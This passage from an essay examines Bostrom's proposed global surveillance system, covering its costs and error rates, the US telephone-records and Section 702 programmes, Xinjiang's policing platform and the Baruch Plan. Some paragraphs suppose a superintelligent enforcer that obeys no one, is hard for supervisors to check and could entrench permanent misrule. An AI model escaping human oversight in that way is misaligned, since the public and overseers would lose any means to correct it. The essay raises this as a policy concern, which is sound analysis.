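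A society might drift into such a system without deciding to build it. Bostrom expects consumer apps, targeted advertising and public anger about child abuse or small terrorist attacks to encourage more and more monitoring, until full surveillance would require little more. A frightened government might also build the system in a hurry after an attack. He thinks the political will to build it may never appear without an obvious warning of that kind.

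### What it would cost

Bostrom says that at about $140 per person a year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, which would make the annual cost about $1.15 trillion. The United Nations projection of 8.3 billion, given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), would add only $14 billion.

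The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) projects world output for 2026 in two ways. One converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, and the other uses purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The table gives both measures for 2026 and for 2019, when Bostrom's paper appeared and the world had roughly 7.7 billion people.

| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 each | Share of output |
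|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market rates | $88.5 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2019, purchasing-power parity | $140.6 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market rates | $126.3 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.91% |
| 2026, purchasing-power parity | $222.8 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.52% |

The claim is therefore correct today by either measure, but in 2019 it was correct only at purchasing-power parity. Much of the change is due to inflation, which accounts for about half the growth in dollar output at market rates since 2019. If the system's cost had risen with prices, $140 would now be about $167, and the share at market rates would be 1.1 per cent. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports an October growth forecast equal to the one in the April tables, so the April output figures are still reasonable to use.

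The $140 figure is more doubtful. Bostrom supposes, rather than estimates, that the system might cost this much, because cameras, data transmission, storage and computing keep getting cheaper. Spread over a year, $140 comes to 1.6 cents per wearer per hour. If an officer cost only $2 an hour, employing one for every 125 wearers would use up the entire budget, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Even if officers looked at each person's feed for only five minutes a month, the system would need about 4 million of them, each working 2,000 hours a year.

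Bostrom thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But that saving depends on using the system against ordinary crime every day. If governments kept it mostly in reserve, as he suggests elsewhere, they would still have to pay for the police, courts and prisons it was supposed to replace.

### How many attacks it could miss

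How reliable the system must be depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. In the worst case, a single success ends civilization. If 8,200 people try independently and the system misses each attempt with probability *m*, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *m*)^8,200. To keep that chance at 99 per cent or higher, *m* must be no more than about 1.2 in a million.

| Attempts intercepted | Chance that none of 8,200 succeeds | Chance that none of 82 succeeds |
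|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero | 44% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 92% |
| 99.99% | 44% | 99.2% |
| 99.999% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 99.9999% | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Weaker weapons require a far lower interception rate. If each successful attack killed a million people, intercepting a little over 85 per cent of 8,200 attempts would keep the death toll below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, although more than a billion people could still die. Interception therefore needs to be "near-perfect" only against the most destructive weapons, and the required rate is much lower if there are few attackers.

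The table covers only one round of attempts. If 8,200 new people tried every year, the system could miss only one in about 41 million attempts for civilization to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 50 years. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but one attacker might find a way to fool the software and tell others, and many attempts would then succeed together. Attackers would have a strong incentive to look for such a trick, and researchers have found it easy to fool image-recognition software.

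It would also be hard to verify that a system met the standard. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than 1.2 attempts in a million, testers would have to stage about 2.4 million realistic attacks, and the system would have to detect them all. Testers could not stage attacks with weapons not yet invented, so they would have to assume that the system would recognize unfamiliar plots as reliably as familiar ones.

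### How many innocent people it would flag

Software that rarely misses an attack will usually raise many false alarms, because it has to treat weaker signs as suspicious. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each year, it would flag 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each of the 8,200 plotters. A flagged person would then have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

Bostrom thinks that if easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also imagines governments detaining anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. This is nearly the same standard, since a 1 per cent chance means 99 innocent people for each plotter. To stay within the hundred-to-one ratio, the software could flag at most one innocent person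 in 10,000 each year if there were 8,200 plotters, or one in a million if there were 82.

But being flagged is much less serious than being imprisoned, and the graded responses in Bostrom's design are meant to keep most false alarms minor. If officers cleared nine out of ten innocent people after a short conversation, only 820,000 would face anything worse, which would lower the ratio of innocent people to plotters to 100 to one. But if officers also wrongly cleared one in 1,000 real plotters, about eight would go free, and any one of them could end civilization. The officers would need an error rate of about one in a million too, and so would the police who responded to their calls.

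Review by random citizens could in principle be that accurate. If each of 100 viewers independently had a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot from a clip, fewer than ten would vote to investigate for only about 0.4 in every million real plots. At 20 per cent, the panel would miss about 2.3 plots in 1,000, which is far too many. The panel's accuracy depends on whether the clip shows something that a fair number of ordinary people would find suspicious. If it shows only something that millions of people do, adding viewers will not help.

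### Why replace the officers with a superintelligence?

Some readers take these figures as a reason to prefer a superintelligent police force to a human one. A machine would not get tired or bored, and it could watch every feed as closely as an officer could watch a few. It might also find patterns that no officer would notice, such as a connection between a purchase and a conversation two years earlier.

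Human staff would also be a danger. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a workforce of 4 million would include about four such people. The real number could be higher, because someone planning an attack would have a reason to apply for the job. Software and supervisors would watch the officers, but other people would have to run that software and supervise the supervisors. Handing the whole task to one machine would remove the human staff, but a single flaw would then affect every feed at once, whereas different officers make different mistakes.

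Greater intelligence would not remove the false alarms if harmless and harmful preparations looked alike in the available evidence. Suppose a million people each year assemble glass, metal and a battery in exactly the way a bomber would, up to the last step, and 8,200 of them are bombers. If nothing else distinguishes them, even a perfect reasoner could only give each person a 0.82 per cent chance of being a bomber. To stop every bomber, it would also have to stop 991,800 innocent people, or about 121 for each bomber.

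A superintelligence could look for more evidence, but only by searching further into people's conversations, relationships and pasts. It could also wait until the bombers did something different from everyone else. If it reacted faster than the police and had some means of intervening in time, it could wait longer and so would stop fewer innocent people. But waiting would be little use if the final step took a second. The authorities could instead ban the whole activity. Stopping a harmless hobbyist would then no longer count as a false alarm, but everyone would lose the use of ordinary materials.

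Bostrom says that whether an attack can feasibly be intercepted depends on the weapon, and in particular on how long the attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether anyone can distinguish them from acts that society wants to allow. A superintelligence would be most valuable where the preparations were long and gave real but subtle signs, and would have much less advantage over human police where the preparations were short and looked innocent.

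### Safeguards against misuse

Bostrom's first safeguard is to keep the system mostly on standby, despite the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He illustrates that risk by quoting Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities activated only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove.

Standby mode also weakens the protection, because it works only if someone learns of the danger in time to switch the system on. If the first person to discover an easy method of mass destruction kept it secret and used it, the system would still be off. Leaving it on all the time would cover that case, but would have all the drawbacks that standby is supposed to avoid.

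Bostrom's second safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed where possible. Bostrom thinks cryptography and machine learning might make a system effective and fairly resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice.

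A method for searching phone records illustrates on a small scale what Bostrom has in mind. Police investigating a series of crimes may want to know which phones were near every scene. Normally they would have to examine complete lists of the phones that connected to nearby masts, though most of the owners have no connection to the crimes. The computer scientists Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford designed a way to compare the lists in encrypted form, revealing only the numbers that appear on all of them. This works because the police know exactly what they are looking for. The Panopticon's software, however, would have to interpret everything people did, because nobody could specify an unknown weapon in advance, so it would process far more information than it disclosed.

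Requiring several keyholders creates a trade-off between preventing abuse and responding to emergencies. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper use and a 99 per cent chance of agreeing in time during a real emergency. If all five must agree, one in 100,000 improper requests succeeds, but the system fails to start in about 5 per cent of emergencies. If any three are enough, it almost always starts, but about 0.9 per cent of improper requests succeed. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently, but a government that could threaten or replace one of them could probably do the same to the others, and a frightening attack might persuade them all to approve something they would normally refuse.

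In another note Bostrom lists further ways a well-meant project could go wrong. People might subvert it while building it, or it might have faults that appear only after a period of normal use. Even if it worked as planned, other governments might copy it without the democratic safeguards. He still thinks protection against Type-1 threats could be worth some increase in the risk of totalitarianism. Whether it is worth that risk depends on how often governments would abuse such a system, and the surveillance systems they have built are better evidence of that than any design.

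### The liberal objections

Liberal critics object even to a well-run system. One critic assumes that honest officials run it, that it works extremely well and covers the whole world, and that people have agreed to it democratically, but still sees serious harms. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to form new ideas, which often begin as unpopular ones, and that surveillance encourages them to be conventional. This would happen even if officials never punished anyone for an opinion, because people change their behaviour when they think somebody may be watching.

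Bostrom makes a similar point himself. He says people who believe everything is "on the record" might become blander and more guarded, and that an intolerant majority could leave dissenters with nowhere to hide. He also sees possible benefits, including lighter punishments and more trust between strangers. The critic is less sure that trust would grow, because constant monitoring might make people more suspicious and trusting someone may mean less if a machine guarantees their good behaviour.

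The critic also worries that people who trusted one system to stop every attack might neglect vaccines, emergency plans and other defences, which would make any failure worse. The system's purpose could also expand. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. But once the cameras were in place, using them against theft or an unauthorized protest would take little extra effort, and governments disagree about which acts deserve punishment. Officials could also use the cameras to stay in power, possibly permanently.

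Bostrom could reply that losing civilization would be worse, but people would lose their privacy whether or not a black ball exists.

### What Bostrom endorses

Defenders say critics often misread Bostrom as recommending the Panopticon. He explains in a note that he chose Orwellian names for its parts as a reminder of the full range of ways people could use such a system. The Next Web's 2019 article on an early draft, *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains*, called his four routes to stabilization "terrifying" but noted that he was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct.

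In an online exchange, one defender argued that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological weapon could kill billions. Bostrom's wording in that passage is weaker still, since he asks states for continuous surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse almost perfectly. The critic admitted using some loose language but pointed to the paper's opening summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention appears.

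Bostrom claims that general protection against Type-1 black balls requires universal surveillance, but he leaves open whether its dangers outweigh that benefit and never recommends building the Panopticon. Critics who attack him for proposing it are therefore wrong about his conclusion, but they can reasonably dispute his claim that such surveillance would be necessary.

The critic in the exchange also doubted that surveillance would be enough, because a government that could watch everyone could stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even create them to keep its position. Bostrom's argument concerns the ability to intercept attacks, which protects the public only if whoever controls it wants to use it that way.

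## Bulk surveillance in the United States and Xinjiang

Nobody has built Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but two governments have collected data on whole populations in the name of preventing terrorism. The United States gathered records of most Americans' telephone calls from 2001 to 2015, and China has run a police platform covering everyone in its western region of Xinjiang since about 2016. These systems' record of preventing terrorism, and the other uses officials made of them, bear on the argument's fifth premise, that human institutions either cannot provide near-perfect interception or could not safely be trusted with it.

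### The American telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect everybody's telephone records in bulk, not just those of suspects. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and at the time heard only the government's side, took over authorizing the collection. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

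Each record listed the phone numbers on a call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each telephone had 75 contacts that no other telephone shared, one search would reach about 428,000 numbers.

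Intelligence officials listed 54 successes against terrorism that this programme or a separate one, under a law called Section 702, had contributed to. Twelve involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorts those twelve by what the records added. The Board is an independent agency within the executive branch, and its members had access to classified material.

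| What the telephone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

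Some cases appear in more than one row. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA uncovered it while monitoring a known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, when it intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, to Colorado and followed him to New York, where he discovered that he was being watched and abandoned the plot. The bulk records contributed one previously unknown telephone number for an accomplice the FBI had already identified.

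The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to other open investigations, so the Board thought agents might have found him anyway.

Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the majority measured the programme's value too narrowly, and Brand argued that it might prove its worth only when the country faced another large plot. Bostrom's case for surveillance has the same form, since a system designed for a very rare catastrophe could be worth having even if seven years passed without one. But the telephone programme could be judged on the smaller plots it did work on, and in nearly every case it repeated what the FBI had learned by other means. Intelligence officials had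 chosen the twelve cases, presumably because they were the strongest available.

This evidence concerns only call records, which cannot show what someone is building in a kitchen. Their failure to uncover plots does not prove that cameras around everyone's neck would fail too. But the evidence shows that officials can sincerely describe a system as vital when it has achieved very little, and that outsiders may need access to secret files to find out.

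### Broken rules without bad intentions

The Board saw no evidence of bad faith or significant intentional misuse in the programme, but the NSA broke the court's rules for years. Its software compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers. Officials had approved fewer than 2,000 of these for searching. Engineers had built the list before the court set its rules, and the NSA kept using it afterwards. The NSA said it had understood the rules to apply only to "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity".

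Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts also searched the records without knowing it. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts then searched for 280 foreign phone numbers without the required finding of suspicion. For about six months in 2009, Walton made the NSA get the court's permission before each search. The agency later found nearly 3,000 files that it should have deleted and learned that a telephone company had been sending it customers' credit card numbers.

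The NSA's director told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The most persistent violation came from software that worked as programmed, while the people responsible for it described it inaccurately to the court. If a more capable machine replaced human officers, it might follow its rules better, but its supervisors would have even more trouble checking whether it did.

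Employees elsewhere in the agency did deliberately misuse its interception systems. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 confirmed cases since 2003, several of which involved spying on partners or former partners. That is a small number for so large an agency, but it includes only people who were caught or confessed.

### How the programme ended

Three of the Board's members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme, because records of every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation. A federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion in May 2015. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215, and the NSA ended the programme that November.

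Under the replacement, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA obtained those within two steps of a number the court had approved. The law was narrower, but in 2017 the NSA still received more than 500 million records, many of them duplicates, for 40 targets. The following year it began deleting everything it had collected under the new law, because companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in 2020. The Board later reported that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

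In 2020 an appeals court ruled in Moalin's case that the bulk collection had been illegal, but it upheld his conviction because it found that the collection had not tainted the evidence against him. The court added that officials' public statements had given an impression of the programme's importance that the classified record did not support.

Courts and Congress ended an ineffective system of mass surveillance, which is some evidence against the fear that such systems are permanent. But it had run for about twelve years before Snowden's leak, and no public court ruled against it until after that.

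### Section 702 and AI in 2026

The main dispute in American surveillance law has since moved to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. Nearly 350,000 people are targeted each year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). When a target communicates with an American, the agencies also collect the American's side of the exchange, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant.

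The case for Section 702's usefulness is stronger than it was for the telephone records. Officials used Section 702 to intercept Zazi's emails. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the government attributes more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information collected under it. That figure shows that officials rely on the programme, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the programme has stopped. Collection under Section 702 also starts from particular foreign targets, so its successes are better evidence for targeted surveillance than for watching everyone.

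Its record of misuse is worse. FBI officials repeatedly broke their own standards when they searched the data for information about the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to a court order described in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). Civil liberties groups also cite searches on journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

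FBI director Kash Patel says more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that the figure covers only searches that officials log as searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals or records the law requires. It still approved another year of collection, and the government had not published the ruling in October, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

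Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Collection continued because the law lets the court's one-year approval stand until it expires on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Some legislators wanted to renew the law through the annual defence bill, but this was still undecided on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

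Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen groups opposing the renewal wrote to congressional leaders that AI makes it cheaper and easier to compile Americans' data and reveal their habits, associations and beliefs. The groups are campaigning for Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data from commercial brokers when they would otherwise need a warrant. Their letter does not measure how much AI analysis the government does, but its reasoning is sound. An agency that held a billion messages in 2013 could read only a tiny fraction of them, so the shortage of analysts protected most people's privacy even where the law did not.

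### What the Xinjiang platform records

Xinjiang is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and a bombing at a market there killed dozens in 2014. In 2016 a state-owned military contractor announced that it would build a system to predict terrorism by collating data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. Police call it the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

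Most of what outsiders know about the platform's daily use comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. The researchers could see what the app prompted officials to record and investigate, but they could not log in or examine the central system. Their evidence is therefore stronger on what officials looked for than on how the platform decided whom to flag.

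The app asks for a person's height, blood type, car colour, religious and political status, bank account and relatives. The platform links this information to the person's identity card number and adds data from checkpoints, petrol stations, cameras and devices that detect nearby phones. It also tracks the locations of people's phones, identity cards and vehicles.

Many of the triggers for an investigation have no obvious connection with violence:

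- using more electricity than the platform treats as normal
- using a phone registered to somebody else
- leaving one's registered area without police permission
- staying abroad "for too long"
- being related to someone who has a new phone number

The app also lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people to whom officials should pay special attention. Officials also find it suspicious when people avoid using the front door or rarely socialize with neighbours. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to another person.

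Surveillance in Xinjiang has also relied heavily on human labor. Since 2014, the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit homes regularly, question families and enter the answers into apps. If they all served at once, there would be about one official for every 125 of the region's 25 million people. The same ratio worldwide would require 66 million officials. One official said his colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from the work the surveillance platform required.

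### From a flag to a camp

When the platform flags someone, it sends an official an "investigative mission" with the person's details and a form to fill in. The official visits or questions the person, may search their phone, and reports whether they seem suspicious. The platform also generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining.

According to Chinese government documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four districts of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training" and placed 706, or about 3 per cent, in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications. If they are genuine, most of the people flagged that week lost their freedom without entering the criminal justice system.

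Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps in Xinjiang held up to a million people. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and some suffered torture. The organisation concludes that gathering information to counter real terrorism did not seem to be a central goal of the surveillance platform.

The UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang in August 2022. It found serious human rights violations, including a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention from 2017 to 2019, and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It based these findings partly on official documents and interviews with former detainees.

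China's government rejected the assessment as based on disinformation from hostile forces. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that turned people away from extremism, and says that all trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. It also claims to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, and says the region has had no terrorist attack since December 2016.

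That last claim is the best argument that the platform works, but outsiders cannot verify it because the government controls information about violence in the region. Even if it is true, the platform began operating at about the same time as mass detention, thousands of new street-corner police stations and much tighter border controls, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed. The American programme's claimed successes fell from twelve to almost none after an independent body examined them, and no such body has been able to examine the claims about Xinjiang.

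Even if all 13,000 people the government arrested as terrorists really were terrorists, a million detainees would mean about 77 for each one. Xinjiang's tolerance for false alarms therefore came close to the hundred-to-one ratio in Bostrom's scenario, but without the destroyed cities that he thought would make the public accept it.

### Protest and the survival of regimes

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman measured whether AI surveillance helps a government control dissent. They compared nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest in their area.

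The economists tested whether the technology worked by using the weather, which officials cannot control and which sometimes makes protests more likely. In places that had already bought a great deal of facial-recognition technology, the same weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of places with more and fewer cameras, since places that expect trouble also buy more cameras. It is still indirect, because those places may have strengthened their police in other ways, and journalists may report fewer protests where control is tighter. The economists also found that companies with police contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers, so spending on repression helped to fund better technology.

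Fewer local protests do not necessarily make a regime last longer. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, examined 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 of which collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average, a category that includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. But secure, wealthy regimes can afford more of all three, so the comparison cannot show whether the repression helped them survive.

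Surveillance has not made protest impossible either. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, and many Chinese people blamed pandemic restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds protested in Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and then across the country. Within two weeks the government had abandoned most of the restrictions. Police later used phone data and cameras to find some of the protesters.

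Mass surveillance therefore seems to be better at protecting governments from popular opposition than at preventing terrorism, although the evidence on both points is limited. Protests are common and their participants appear in public, so cameras can identify them much more easily than someone preparing an unfamiliar weapon alone.

### Would a machine have done better?

A supporter of a superintelligent enforcer can cite both cases as evidence for premise 5, because it was people who misread court orders, spied on former partners, searched for protesters and ran detention camps. A machine would have no personal relationships or career to influence it, and it could apply the same rule to everyone.

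But this helps only with abuses that subordinates commit against their instructions, and the officials in Xinjiang were following theirs. The app scored their performance and logged their locations, and the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. A machine that obeyed the same leaders would have carried out the same policy without needing 200,000 people who might refuse.

A machine that obeyed nobody would be immune to such orders, but if its own aims were wrong the misrule might be permanent.

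An enforcer would also need cameras, databases and companies with a legal duty to supply data, and whoever gained control of it would get all of these at once. Such an apparatus can pass easily from one authority to another. When the court took over the American programme from the president in 2006, collection continued without a pause, and the alert list stayed in use even though the rules forbade it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, so that nobody can concentrate power to an extreme degree, which a single global enforcer would have to do.

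### Could the system stop at acts that nearly everyone condemns?

Under Bostrom's limit, the enforcer would act only against things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, so in principle it would leave protest, religion and ordinary crime alone. Neither the US nor the Xinjiang system had exactly this limit, but the stated aim of both was to stop terrorism, which almost everyone condemns.

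Restricting surveillance to terrorism and extremism did not restrain the government in Xinjiang, because the government decided what those words covered. Chinese rules against them extend to "abnormal" beards and to baby names that "exaggerate religious fervor". A vote would not necessarily have protected the victims either. The 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang are about 0.9 per cent of China's population, so more than 99 per cent of the country could condemn a practice that every Turkic Muslim there valued. One per cent of the world's population is 82 million people. A limit on a global enforcer would therefore have to name particular harms, such as killing thousands of people, instead of relying on how many people disapprove.

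Even a precise list of harms to prevent would not limit what the system had to watch, because most signs of preparation are things that nobody condemns. Unusually high electricity use, for example, could come from a secret laboratory or from heating a home in a cold winter. The platform's designers may have set out to detect bomb-making and still ended up with a list of ordinary habits.

The American programmes suggest that surveillance can stay limited to a narrow purpose under some conditions. Analysts could search the telephone records only to investigate terrorism and only after one of 22 officials had approved the number, and each search was logged. The NSA broke these rules often, but the Board found no sign that it had used the records against political opponents. Under Section 702, far more people could run searches, and for a much wider range of reasons, and some looked up protesters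 and campaign donors. The comparison is imperfect because the Board could find only the abuses that left a trace.

Outsiders could also restrict the telephone programme. A judge demanded explanations, a board read the secret files, and Congress could change the law. An enforcer able to overrule governments would have no such outside check unless its builders gave some outside body the power to shut it down. Anyone who wanted to misuse the enforcer, or to carry out the kind of attack it was meant to stop, would then try to take control of that body first.

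## The Baruch Plan for a world nuclear authority

Even if every government could watch its whole population, nobody would be policing the governments, so the argument's fifth premise also assumes that human institutions cannot settle the gravest conflicts between states. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to settle one such conflict, over nuclear weapons. An international authority would have run the world's dangerous nuclear plants and inspected the rest, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that cheated. States never created the authority, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

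### From inspection to ownership

American officials in 1946 feared a hostile state, not individuals. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), they assumed that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union could attack at any time and that American air defences would fail. In January, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains that Acheson realized he needed people with more time and technical skill. He turned to a board led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

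The board concluded that inspection alone would not work. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could keep their own power stations, using "denatured" fuel that experts of the time believed could not go into a weapon. Such fuel is not technically possible.

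The Authority would also do its own research, including weapons research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, this was because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognize new threats. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system broke down.

The Authority's ownership of fuel plants would have made cheating easier to detect. Where countries may lawfully make nuclear fuel, inspectors have to judge what each plant is for. If the Authority alone could make it, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The police in Xinjiang had no such clear sign of a violation to look for.

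### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, which Baruch first revised. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) called for "an international law with teeth in it". The treaty would set penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He suggested the UN could also hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

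Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers could block such penalties. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in nuclear matters because he thought there would be no time for debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch did not claim that the system would be perfect. He quoted a November 1945 declaration in which the American, British and Canadian leaders admitted that no safeguards could guarantee to stop an aggressive country from building the bomb. The plan's backers thought it worth having even without the near-perfect interception that premise 4 requires.

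Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. The table sets the three proposals side by side.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | The Authority | Mostly private companies, under licence and inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants making bomb material | The Authority | The Authority | No international ownership |
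| American bombs | Handed over in phases | Disposed of once controls were working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Response to cheating | Openness and cooperation | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

### The Soviet objections and the vote

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone knew whether controls worked, and Baruch's required the Soviet Union to allow a survey of its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have quit partway through after giving up very little.

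In public, the two governments argued mainly about the formal veto. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a *New York Herald Tribune* report, quotes Gromyko's complaint that Baruch's proposal contradicted the UN Charter and undermined the Security Council. But Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless to either side. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat whatever the Council's rules were.

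The Commission voted ten to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, though Kihss called it a triumph for the American plan. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan had no chance of being adopted by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

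### Doubts about both sides' sincerity

Historians disagree about whether Baruch wanted an agreement. Some think he designed the plan as propaganda, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Others think he was offering the most the United States could safely give up. He may also have wanted to protect private companies, or to avoid looking like a messenger for Acheson and Lilienthal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the people who wrote the original report sincerely believed it could work, but that Truman had lost interest by mid-1946.

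The Soviet leaders were no keener on an agreement. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, so their view of how much each side was to blame could still change.

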